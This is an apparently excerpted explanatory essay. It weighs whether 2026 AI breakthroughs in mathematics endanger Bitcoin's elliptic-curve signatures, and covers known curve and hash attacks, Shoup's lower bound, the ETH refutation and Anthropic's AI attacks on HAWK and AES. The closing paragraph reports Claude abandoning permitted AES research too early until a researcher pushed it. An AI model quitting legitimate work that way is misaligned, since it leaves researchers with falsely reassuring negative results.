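The critics objected mainly to OpenAI's conduct and to what it would do to their profession. Few of the reactions suggested that the models were weaker than OpenAI said, although the association wrote of manuscripts "purporting" to contain solutions and Wilton expected the checking to take months. On the models' ability, Drake, who is not a mathematician, was repeating what many mathematicians had been telling one another since the previous day.

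### Was it "mathematical superintelligence"?

Drake did not define the phrase. A machine could surpass the best mathematicians by working faster, working in more fields, or having deeper ideas, and the evidence differs for each.

The models were fast. The 88 hours for Navier–Stokes are slightly misleading, because if 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. But no university can get that much work from its staff in four days. The typical October result took far less, and a mathematician probably wouldn't finish the background reading on a major open problem in three hours.

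The evidence for breadth is even stronger. Within a few weeks, the same model produced new theorems in number theory, topology, group theory and the theory of computation, and specialists in several fields recognised the problems as the ones they cared about most. No living mathematician does research at this level in so many areas. Breadth also improves individual results, since both the unit distance construction and the solutions that surprised Sauer use ideas from one field in another.

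The depth of the proofs is harder to judge. Leech and colleagues considered the zeta function result unprecedented but found little originality in the proof, in which the model made two existing methods compatible. Moshkovitz, however, saw "alien craziness" in the Unique Games proof. Some of the models' success may come from trying known techniques in more combinations than people have time for, but experts had known those techniques for years and failed to solve the problems.

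Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Counterexamples might be a weaker sign of depth than general proofs, because a machine can sometimes find one by searching. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a wider survey by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

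The survey also shows that 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. The new rate is about seventy times the earlier average. Mentions measure a problem's fame rather than its difficulty, and the count includes two months after Drake made his argument, but neither point comes close to explaining so large an increase.

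As Nicholas Williams pointed out in his reaction to the release, mathematicians also choose questions, propose conjectures and explain why a result is true. There is little evidence that AI was better than people at these tasks. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, and Moshkovitz found the explanation in the Unique Games paper dreadful. If superintelligence means surpassing people at everything mathematicians do, Drake's claim was premature.

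Only the narrower ability matters for his warning, though. The elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem is already precisely stated, and a thief could use a working method even if nobody could follow the explanation of it. The success rate matters more. In October the model failed to make reportable progress on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, so superhuman ability did not mean that it could solve any particular problem on demand.

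AI continued to solve the hardest mathematical problems after Drake's post. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he advised against being sure. He woke the next morning to the news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved a generalised form of the hypothesis with the company's models (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge announced the proof in four pages on his website and published 17 million lines of Lean code the same day, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*.

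Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own within hours (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The theorem concerns the permanent, a determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus, so for a two-by-two table of numbers it is ad + bc instead of ad − bc. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables. Both companies proved that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, which researchers had been trying to show since the late 1970s.

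## Are elliptic curves easier to attack than hash functions?

Drake's one technical reason for expecting hash functions to outlast elliptic curves was that curves have "rich structure". He cited Schoof, Frobenius and pairings as examples, and contrasted curves with hash functions, which designers build to have as little structure as possible. Structure here means any regularity that lets you replace a long calculation with a short one. For instance, you can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 × 101 = 5,050. This shortcut doesn't work for a hundred random numbers.

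Attackers have used mathematical structure to break several systems related to ECDSA, sometimes in a single paper. But each of those attacks relied on a condition that secp256k1 and P-256 don't meet. Hash functions also have a worse record than Drake's contrast suggests, although most of the breaks affected a property that hidden keys don't depend on.

### Schoof, Frobenius and pairings

"Schoof" is an algorithm by the Dutch mathematician René Schoof that counts the points on a curve. Galbraith's *Supersingular Elliptic Curves* dates it to a 1983 technical report. A curve modulo a 256-bit prime p has far too many points to list, but the total is p + 1 − t for some whole number t between −2√p and 2√p. Schoof found a quick way to calculate the remainder when t is divided by a small prime such as 3 or 5. For a 256-bit p, the remainders for the first 27 primes determine t. The toy curve modulo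 17 has 18 points, the nine multiples of G and nine others, so its t is 0.

People who design curves need this count. *The State of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Koblitz, Menezes and Vanstone, 2000) explains that n, the number of multiples of G, should be prime. Otherwise an attacker can work out the private key modulo each prime factor of n separately, which takes much less work. Schoof's algorithm is therefore mainly useful to defenders. It gives the length of the list of multiples, but not where a particular public key lies on it.

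The Frobenius map raises both coordinates of a point to the power p. This leaves ordinary points unchanged, because a^p and a always have the same remainder when divided by p. But it moves the extra points that appear when coordinates can come from a larger number system, such as the one made by adding a square root of 3 to the numbers modulo 17, where 3 has none. The map satisfies an equation in which t is a coefficient, and Schoof's algorithm uses that equation to find t.

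On some curves, Frobenius also speeds up the arithmetic. These curves use a system of 2^m elements instead of the numbers modulo a prime, and there the map does move ordinary points. According to Koblitz and colleagues, it also speeds up the standard attack by a factor of up to √m. For m = 163, that is a factor of about 13, which lowers security by less than four bits.

Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, has a different symmetry. Modulo its p, the number 1 has three cube roots, and multiplying x by any of them doesn't change x³ + 7. Each point (x, y) therefore has two partners with the same y. Bitcoin software uses these partners to check signatures faster. Attackers can use them too, but only to speed up an attack by a factor of √3, which is less than one bit. The SafeCurves project counts the symmetry against secp256k1 as a precaution, although nobody has published a way to get a larger speedup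 from it. P-256 has no such symmetry.

A pairing takes two points and returns a number in a larger system. It turns multipliers into exponents: e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab). Cryptographers use pairings to do things that ECDSA can't. For example, the computers that vote on Ethereum's blocks sign with a pairing-based scheme called BLS, which lets the network merge thousands of signatures into one and check them together. BLS needs a specially designed curve, different from the secp256k1 curve that protects users' accounts.

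### Moving the problem to a finite field

In 1991 Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone showed how to attack some curves with a pairing, e. If Q = dG, then e(Q, T) = e(G, T)^d for a suitable fixed point T. An attacker can calculate both pairings and then search for the private key d as an exponent instead of a multiplier. This search takes place in a finite field, a finite number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the numbers modulo a prime.

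This helps because discrete logarithms are much easier to find in finite fields. Suppose you want to know which power of 2 leaves the remainder 59 on division by 101. Multiplying 59 by 2⁴ gives 944, which leaves 35, and 35 = 5 × 7. If you already know that 2²⁴ leaves 5 and 2⁹ leaves 7, then 59 × 2⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2²⁴ × 2⁹ = 2³³, so the answer is 2²⁹. This method is called index calculus. Because many numbers split into small primes, a table of exponents for those primes is enough to find the exponents of all the others.

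Points on an elliptic curve don't split into small primes. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985, and Koblitz and colleagues describe the absence of an index-calculus method as the curves' main advantage. NIST treats a 256-bit curve as roughly equal in strength to a 3,072-bit finite field. Curves have plenty of structure, but cryptographers adopted them because they lacked the kind that had been most useful to attackers.

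The pairing attack works only if the finite field is small enough. The field has p^k elements, where k is the smallest number for which n divides p^k − 1. On the toy curve, 9 doesn't divide 17 − 1 = 16, but it does divide 17² − 1 = 288, so k = 2 and the field has 289 elements. The toy curve is one of the supersingular curves, for which k is never more than 6.

A randomly chosen curve is almost certainly not supersingular. Koblitz and colleagues estimate that the attack loses its advantage once k exceeds the square of the logarithm of p, which is about 31,000 for a 256-bit prime. For both secp256k1 and P-256, k has 77 digits. Writing down a single element of the field with pᵏ elements would take about 10⁷⁸ bits.

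### The breakthrough of 2013

Some finite fields have turned out to be much weaker than people thought. In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé described a new discrete logarithm algorithm for fields of small characteristic, whose size is a high power of a small prime, such as 2^m or 3^m. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows only a little faster than a fixed power of the key length. The elements of these fields behave like polynomials, and the algorithm factors them in ways that have no known counterpart for whole numbers modulo a large prime.

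The new methods greatly weakened some elliptic curves. Cryptographers had proposed certain supersingular curves over fields with 2^m elements for pairings, believing these offered 128 bits of security. In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel estimated that one of the curves offered about 59 bits, just under the 60 Drake considers within reach of a large GPU cluster.

This is the closest published precedent for Drake's scenario. In less than two years, and without any new kind of hardware, mathematicians reduced an elliptic curve's security from 128 bits to 59. But they already knew that a pairing linked this curve to a finite field of manageable size, so a better attack on the field was also a better attack on the curve. No such link exists for secp256k1 and P-256, because their embedding degree k is enormous. They are also defined modulo a single 256-bit prime, so their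 characteristic is as large as it can be for curves of that size.

### Anomalous curves and extension fields

A curve is anomalous if it has exactly p points. In the late 1990s, Igor Semaev, Nigel Smart, and the team of Takakazu Satoh and Kiyomichi Araki independently found that such curves give no protection. They converted point addition into ordinary addition modulo p. The equation Q = dG then becomes b = da for two known numbers a and b, and the attacker finds d by division. In *Evaluation of discrete logarithms in a group of p-torsion points*, Semaev (1998) showed that the number of operations grows in proportion to ln p, which is about 177 for a 256-bit prime.

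Designers can avoid the attack by counting a curve's points and rejecting the curve if the total, n, equals p. On secp256k1, n is about 4 × 10³⁸ less than p, and on P-256 it is about 9 × 10³⁷ less. The attack works only when n and p are exactly equal, and Koblitz and colleagues saw no sign that it extends to other curves.

Faster attacks also exist for some curves over extension fields, which have q^m elements for some m greater than 1. Vitse (2009), in *Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem*, describes a form of index calculus that beats the square-root methods when m is at least 3 and q is large enough. This excludes secp256k1 and P-256, for which m is 1. The University of Oxford talk abstract *Towards better attacks on the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem* says that nobody uses the curves for which index calculus has worked best.

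Designers can test for all these known weaknesses, but not for one known only to the person who chose the curve. Many cryptographers suspected that P-256 might hide such a weakness, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the random-looking seed that determines the curve's equation. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that work by Anthropic researchers cleared the NSA's seeds in October 2026. This removes the worry about a deliberate trap, but not about a weakness nobody had noticed.

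### The collapse of SIDH

In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH), a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key. It used elliptic curves but was designed to resist quantum computers. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that preserves the addition of points. In SIDH, the private key is an isogeny, and the public key includes the curve it leads to. By July 2022, a version called SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's search for post-quantum standards.

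At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed setting in about an hour on one processor core. It used a theorem about gluing curves together that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Nobody had used the theorem to attack SIDH in the eleven years since SIDH appeared.

The attack requires knowing where the secret isogeny sent certain known points, which SIDH users had to publish along with the final curve so that both sides would arrive at the same key. ECDSA has no secret isogeny. Everyone uses the same public curve, and the only secret is the multiplier d. The attack on SIDH therefore did not help anyone find a bitcoin private key, but it shows that a scheme can appear secure for a decade and then fail within days.

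A lattice-based signature scheme called HAWK had a similar fate in July 2026. Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) recounts that its authors withdrew it from NIST's process a day after Anthropic published an attack that used a hidden symmetry. The secret 2026 findings that AI companies reportedly gave the US government can't yet be compared with these cases, because no public paper explains what is wrong with P-256 or with curves in general, as int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) points out.

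### Attempts on ordinary curves

Researchers have also looked for structure to exploit in curves without a special weakness. When Miller proposed elliptic curves for cryptography, he considered whether index calculus could attack them and what could replace the small primes it uses. The natural candidates were points with small fractions as coordinates on a related curve over the rational numbers. He found that there were too few of them, and moving a given point from the curve modulo p to the related curve looked hopeless.

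In the late 1990s Joseph Silverman tried the steps in the opposite order, moving the points first and then looking for a curve through them. He named the method xedni calculus ("index" backwards). Koblitz and colleagues called the idea clever and elegant, but analysis showed that it was extremely impractical. The method could also have factored large numbers and found discrete logarithms in finite fields, so a fast version would have broken every major public-key system then in use.

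Such failures are stronger evidence if many people have tried. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort*, reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green used AI models to measure the effort. The models started with about 16,000 candidate papers and estimated how many years of research had gone into attacking each type of public-key problem. Lattices overtook elliptic curves on this measure only recently. The models' output included a caveat that the figures may greatly overstate the time people actually spent.

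Long use can also make people complacent. *Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes, 2008) describes how curves went in sixteen years from an approach many people mistrusted to one hardly anybody questioned.

### Why a faster attack must use structure

Shoup (1997), in *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, proved a limit on what an attacker can do without using structure. In his model, the attacker sees each point only as a meaningless label. The attacker can ask for the label of the sum or difference of two points and can check whether two labels match, but learns nothing about the coordinates. The rho method works under these restrictions.

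The proof runs roughly as follows, for a curve on which n is prime:

1. The attacker starts with G and Q, so every point they can reach has the form aG + bQ for known numbers a and b. Since Q = dG, this is the point (a + bd)G.
2. The labels are random, so they reveal nothing about d unless two different combinations turn out to be the same point.
3. Any two different combinations coincide for at most one of the n possible values of d.
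4. After m steps the attacker has about m²/2 pairs of points, so the chance that any pair coincides is at most about m²/2n.

For a good chance of success, m therefore has to be about √n, which is the number of steps the standard attack takes. An attacker who took 2^60 steps on a 256-bit curve would have about a 1 in 10⁴¹ chance of succeeding.

Because of this limit, even a superhuman mathematician who ignored the coordinates would do no better than the rho method. Shoup concluded that any substantially faster attack on elliptic curves must exploit the way the points are represented. The attacks on supersingular and anomalous curves do this by calculating with the coordinates.

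The theorem partly supports Drake's worry. Any fast classical attack on secp256k1 must use the curve's structure, and finding new uses for structure is mathematical work. AI systems that are good at mathematics are therefore a more relevant threat than faster computers. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the structure of secp256k1 can be exploited or how long it would take to find out, so it doesn't support Drake's estimate of "months".

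Past attacks don't form a trend from which we could predict a date either. The breaks of supersingular curves, anomalous curves, small-characteristic fields and SIDH are spread over about thirty years, and none of them made ordinary curves easier to attack. They do show that mathematical structure can make a system vulnerable.

No one has proved that elliptic-curve cryptography is secure. *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2010) points out that an unconditional proof of security for any public-key system would also prove that P ≠ NP. Shoup's theorem isn't such a proof, because it assumes attackers can't see the points' coordinates, and real attackers can.

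A similar limit applies to hash functions. An attacker who can only feed data into a hash function and look at the fingerprints needs about 2^n attempts to find an input that gives a particular n-bit fingerprint. A faster attack has to use the function's internal structure. Shoup's theorem alone therefore doesn't show that curves are easier to attack. Whether they are depends on how much useful structure an attacker could find in curves and in hash functions.

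### How designers keep structure out of hash functions

Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, cites Ian Cassels's description of cryptography as a mixture of mathematics and muddle. Elliptic curves are mostly mathematics, while SHA-256, the hash function that Bitcoin uses most, has a high proportion of muddle. Cook writes that few people expect a mathematical discovery to threaten SHA-256.

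Hash functions are deliberately designed to muddle their inputs. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) gives the example of BLAKE3, a hash function he helped design. It is a long sequence of three simple operations on strings of bits: addition, rotation, and XOR, which writes a 1 wherever two strings differ. Addition and XOR sometimes give the same result (4 + 1 and 4 XOR 1 are both 5) and sometimes don't (3 + 1 is 4, but 3 XOR 1 is 2). Patterns that survive one operation tend not to survive the other, and Aumasson argues that after many rounds of both, there is no simpler way to describe the calculation than to carry it out.

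Nobody has proved this, and Aumasson has an interest in the reputation of his own design. He also lists exceptions. Poseidon, a hash function for zero-knowledge proofs, consists of algebraic operations that are easy to reason about. Another function, VSH, uses arithmetic like that of RSA encryption. Its designers proved, under a hardness assumption, that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint, but VSH hides its inputs poorly. Drake's contrast therefore holds for the hash functions in Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses, but not for every hash function.

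The best evidence that elliptic curves are easier to attack than hash functions comes from quantum computing. Shor's algorithm works against curves because the multiples of a point repeat in a regular way, and hash functions have no comparable regularity. The best general quantum attack on hash functions, Grover's algorithm, reduces the search for an input that produces a given 160-bit fingerprint from 2^160 steps to about 2^80, which is still a very large amount of work for a quantum computer. The existence of a quantum attack on curves doesn't imply that a classical one exists.

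### Lindell's reply and the record of broken hash functions

Lindell disputed the contrast, writing, "In fact historically hash functions have been more broken than elliptic curves," as Torpey reports. This is correct for widely used standards. MD5 and SHA-1 protected much of the internet for years before researchers broke them, but no one has published a practical attack on a standard 256-bit curve over a prime field.

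A hash function has to resist two kinds of attack. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a preimage attack, the attacker starts with a fingerprint and has to find an input that produces it. Collisions are easier to find because the attacker can choose both inputs. For an n-bit fingerprint, brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts to find a collision and about 2^n to find a preimage.

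| Hash function | Collision by brute force | Best published collision attack | Preimage by brute force | Best published preimage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 (1992) | 2^64 | about 2^18 | 2^128 | about 2^123 |
| SHA-1 (1995) | 2^80 | about 2^61 | 2^160 | nothing faster |
| SHA-256 (2001) | 2^128 | nothing faster | 2^256 | nothing faster |

Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues published the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and a laptop can now find one in about a second. In 2008 another group used this weakness to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. Aumasson explains that the SHA-1 attacks exploited certain differences between inputs that were unusually likely to lead to a predictable difference later in the calculation, which means the function's mixing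 had left some structure in place.

MD5 and even the weaker MD4, which it replaced, have held up far better against preimage attacks than against collision attacks. The best published preimage attack on MD5, from 2009, reduces the work from 2^128 steps by a factor of less than 32. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, it would take more than 300 billion years. In 2008 Gaëtan Leurent reduced the number of steps for a preimage attack on MD4 from 2^128 to about 2^102. By cryptographers' standards this was a serious failure of MD4, but the attack was still completely impractical.

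To steal from an address whose public key is hidden, a thief would need a preimage attack to get from the address back to the key. A collision would only give the thief two keys of their own with the same address. (Collisions can matter for addresses that several people create together, so Bitcoin's newer ones use a longer hash.) Even if Bitcoin had used MD5 to make its addresses, thieves couldn't recover the hidden keys by any published method.

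So Lindell is right about the history, but most of it doesn't apply to Drake's advice. Lindell's count also needs some care, because MD4, MD5 and SHA-1 are closely related designs that were broken with similar techniques. SHA-256 is a more distant descendant of the same family, and Keccak, which Ethereum uses for its addresses, has a completely different design. A fair count of broken elliptic-curve systems would include SIDH and the supersingular curves proposed for pairings, though neither was ever as widely used as MD5.

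Hash functions and elliptic curves have about equally good records against the attacks that matter here. Nobody has published a practical preimage attack on a major hash function, or a practical way to recover keys on a properly chosen 256-bit curve. Lindell can fairly say that history doesn't show curves to be weaker, so Drake's preference for hash functions has to rest on the argument about structure.

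The way the two kinds of system have failed gives that argument some support. Cryptographers reported weaknesses inside MD5 from 1993 onwards, eleven years before the first full collision. Wang's team described a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and software makers had twelve years to replace it before anyone produced a collision. Users of anomalous curves or SIDH would have had no comparable warning, because the first serious attack on each was already practical. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, and the slow decline of hash functions may partly reflect how much computing power collisions used to require. But someone choosing where to keep a large sum for several years could reasonably prefer a system if related systems have failed slowly.

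## Does AI's success at proving theorems carry over to breaking ciphers?

Yehuda Lindell, who runs cryptography at Coinbase and is a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, published the fullest early reply to Drake on 8 October. Torpey reports that Lindell had planned to stay out of the argument, but Drake's post was spreading and he considered it "a really bad take". Lindell wrote that there was "no evidence whatsoever pointing to a break of decades old hardness assumptions" such as the one behind elliptic curves. He added that arguing from AI's "amazing math" to a danger for those curves "has no logical basis whatsoever".

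Lindell was right about the public evidence on elliptic curves. His point about logic is weaker, because AI had already found new attacks on other ciphers in July. Eighteen days after his reply, two companies also announced that their models had overturned a 27-year-old hardness assumption.

### Theorems and algorithms

Lindell argued that a model can prove many theorems without showing that any supposedly hard problem is easy. A model proves a theorem by finding an argument, but to break ECDSA it would have to find a fast algorithm, and there may not be one. OpenAI's zeta function proof, for example, adds to what is known about how the primes are spread but doesn't help anyone calculate a private key. The Unique Games proof, which *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI also formalised in Lean, even establishes that certain problems are hard.

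Lindell said a general break of public-key cryptography would let criminals forge the certificates that identify bank websites, or distribute malware that passes for a banking app or a whole operating system. But he called it fear-mongering to raise such prospects with "zero evidence to this capability existing". Stone (2026) reports in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* that Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the wallet maker Trezor, agreed that no credible published research had undermined ECDSA's mathematics.

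However, theorems and algorithms are less separate than this argument requires. To prove that a computer can solve a problem quickly, mathematicians usually describe a fast method and show that it works. OpenAI's October release contained several such proofs, including the small improvement for Subset Sum. Fortnow lists another, for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37 over more than half a century, and OpenAI's model lowered it to just above 2.25.

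AI had already found two faster algorithms for problems that specialists had worked on for decades, which is the kind of discovery an attacker would need. But neither algorithm has any known use against elliptic curves. The matrix-multiplication methods with the lowest exponents also tend to have so much fixed overhead that programmers don't use them.

### What cheap search does to an unproved assumption

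People trust elliptic curves because many able researchers have looked for a fast attack and failed. Drake's side of the dispute argues that if AI makes this search much easier, researchers may soon do more of it in a year than they used to do in decades.

Suppose, for illustration, that people have spent 10,000 researcher-years on the problem without success. A rule of thumb from Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success in the next researcher-year at about 1 in 10,000. If fifty people work on the problem full time, the chance of a break within a year is about 0.5%. If AI systems supply the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years, the chance is about 9%, even though nobody has learned anything new about curves.

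These percentages can't be used as a forecast. Laplace's rule doesn't account for the possibility that no fast method exists, in which case the risk is zero however hard anyone searches. Also, nobody outside the AI companies knows how much searching their models have done on elliptic curves. But the example does answer Lindell's point about logic, because it shows that AI's general ability in mathematics can be a reason to worry somewhat more about a particular assumption, if somebody applies that ability to it.

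In July, after Anthropic had published its first attacks on ciphers, Matthew Green wrote that "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break ciphers (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that the world was already replacing elliptic curves and RSA with post-quantum schemes, so it could learn which of the mathematical problems behind the new schemes were weak while it was still choosing among them. In the best case, people would have real confidence in the problems that AI tried and failed to break.

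Green made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all the hard problems at once or we live in "Minicrypt". The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo coined that name in the 1990s for a possible world where hash functions work but two strangers can't agree on a secret over a public channel. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* presents the argument that this may be our world. On this view, any mathematical structure simple enough to let strangers agree on a secret is also simple enough for an eavesdropper to exploit.

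That would be a far larger discovery than a break of one scheme. The attacks that have broken public-key schemes so far used different weaknesses in different mathematics, so even a hundred breaks wouldn't prove that every possible scheme must fail. Blockchains would lose less than the rest of the internet in Minicrypt, because although ECDSA would no longer be secure, programmers can build signatures from hash functions alone.

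Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly proposed that blockchains prepare for that kind of failure by adding a hash-based backup signature that they could switch on if ECDSA were broken. The case for this plan doesn't depend on Drake's reasoning about AI, since it makes sense to have a backup for any unproven assumption.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard it is to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT. In one version of the puzzle, a host has a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". Each condition can be satisfied in three ways, and the host wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all.

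With 50 possible guests there are 2^50 lists, about a quadrillion, and each extra guest doubles the number. Cleverer methods skip most of the lists. The best one known before October took roughly 1.31^n steps for n guests, which is under a million when n is 50. Researchers had gradually lowered the base to 1.31 over the years.

Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this progress has a limit. They hypothesized that every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. A method that took 2^√n steps would be compatible with P ≠ NP but would refute the hypothesis, because √n is smaller than cn once n is large enough, however small c is.

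Computer scientists used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. One is finding k people in a crowd of n who all know one another. An obvious method checks every group of k, which takes about n^k steps. The hypothesis implied that no method could do much better for large k.

OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Because √log n eventually grows much faster than log log n, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so no fixed c can be right. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and it works when the conditions have four, five or any other fixed number of options. It therefore also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, which says that as conditions get longer, the number of steps needed approaches that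 of checking every list.

Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, in the process. So two companies had separately found a method that human researchers had missed for 27 years.

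### How people checked it

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams agreed to examine the refutation of Impagliazzo and Paturi's hypothesis.

Both companies had also written their proofs in Lean, which left people to check the formal statements. The next day, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (the exponential time hypothesis) that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result. Its bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but still refutes the hypothesis.

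Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. This is a fair complaint about the printed paper, but it doesn't cast doubt on the Lean proof. By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had also posted their own simpler proofs. Fortnow hadn't verified the result, but thought it "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast".

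### Why it doesn't speed up an attack

The refutation is the strongest public evidence for Drake's general argument. Experts had trusted a hardness assumption for decades, mostly because nobody had found a way around it, and then an AI system found one. Lindell had cited the age of the elliptic-curve assumption as a reason for confidence, but age was a poor guide to the security of the refuted assumption.

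But the hypothesis was about how quickly the number of steps grows as puzzles get larger, and the new algorithm's advantage over the old ones increases extremely slowly. If logarithms are to base 2 and the unknown constant in the exponent is 1, a puzzle with a million variables (guests, in the example) still takes about 2^(0.97n) steps. With 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, the exponent is about half of n.

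Even this overstates what the algorithm does in practice. Szeider used OpenAI's settings to calculate how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the version with the best growth rate, the puzzle would need at least 2^131071 variables and conditions combined, a number with 39,457 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, it would need 2^(10¹⁰) variables. No computer could store a puzzle of either size, and on anything smaller the algorithm is slower than existing methods.

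People who solve such puzzles professionally, for example to check chip designs, use programs that learn from each dead end which other combinations to skip. Fortnow (2026) predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that the new algorithm would never beat these programs, while others were discussing whether some version of it might help in practice.

The discovery also doesn't extend to every hard problem. One can translate Subset Sum or the traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the algorithm gives no improvement. More generally, Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that for any problem whose answers a computer can check in T steps, it can now find an answer in slightly fewer than 2^T steps, the obvious upper bound.

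Recovering a private key is such a problem, but this result is useless for it. Checking a guessed key d means calculating dG and comparing it with Q, which takes several hundred million single-bit operations. The bound on the search is therefore something like 2 to the power of several hundred million, far more than the 2^256 guesses needed to try every key or the about 2^128 steps needed for the rho method.

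The security of ECDSA never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Discrete logarithms could have been easy even if the hypothesis were true, and they aren't easy just because it is false. Fortnow pointed out that the results that did depend on the hypothesis aren't necessarily false either. Researchers have one less reason to think the problems in those results are hard, but this doesn't give them a fast way to solve them.

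Fortnow did not suggest that the refutation endangered ciphers. In 2022 he had predicted a future he called Optiland, in which people would get all the benefits of P = NP "without losing cryptography", and he described another step towards it in the title of his November post.

A theoretical advance can become practical, as the 2013 algorithm for small-characteristic fields did within about a year. But that algorithm helped attack key sizes that cryptographers had seriously proposed, while the 3-SAT algorithm would have to improve enormously before it affected any puzzle small enough to fit in a computer.

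### Anthropic's direct tests on ciphers

Anthropic's researchers had tested AI on ciphers and published the results in July. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, had previously found flaws in several widely used cryptographic libraries, but those were programming mistakes that software updates can fix. According to Anthropic, the model had now found weaknesses in the mathematical designs of ciphers.

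HAWK, the lattice-based signature scheme that its designers later withdrew from NIST's process, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The Anthropic researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management, such as how the AI agents should keep track of their ideas. Two agents looked into the idea that eventually worked. One rejected it too early as infeasible, and the other worked out how to use it.

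The project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For HAWK's small 256 setting, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, recovering a key would take less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. Anthropic published code that runs the attack. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, but designers would have to double the key size to restore the promised security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

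A similar improvement against a 256-bit elliptic curve would halve its security from 128 bits to 64. Breaking it would then take only 16 times as much computation as a 60-bit attack, which Drake considers within reach of a large GPU cluster. But Anthropic's attack depends on a symmetry specific to HAWK, so it doesn't affect other lattice schemes, and elliptic curves use different mathematics.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a harder test, because cryptographers have studied it more than almost any other cipher since NIST adopted it in 2001. It protects data exchanged by two people who already share a key. AES-128, the version with 128-bit keys, scrambles data in ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

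The attack is nowhere near practical even on the shortened cipher. The attacker would need the key's owner to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At 10¹⁸ messages a second, this would take about 1.3 million years.

Claude quickly gave up on its first attempts to attack AES, writing that there was nothing easy to find because "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher then told it to look for something new. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, mostly telling it to aim higher and stay with AES, and Claude found the main idea. A few days later it had a refined attack. The cipher's reputation had apparently discouraged the model from working on a problem where it could make progress, so if an AI finds no attack on elliptic curves, it matters how hard it tried.

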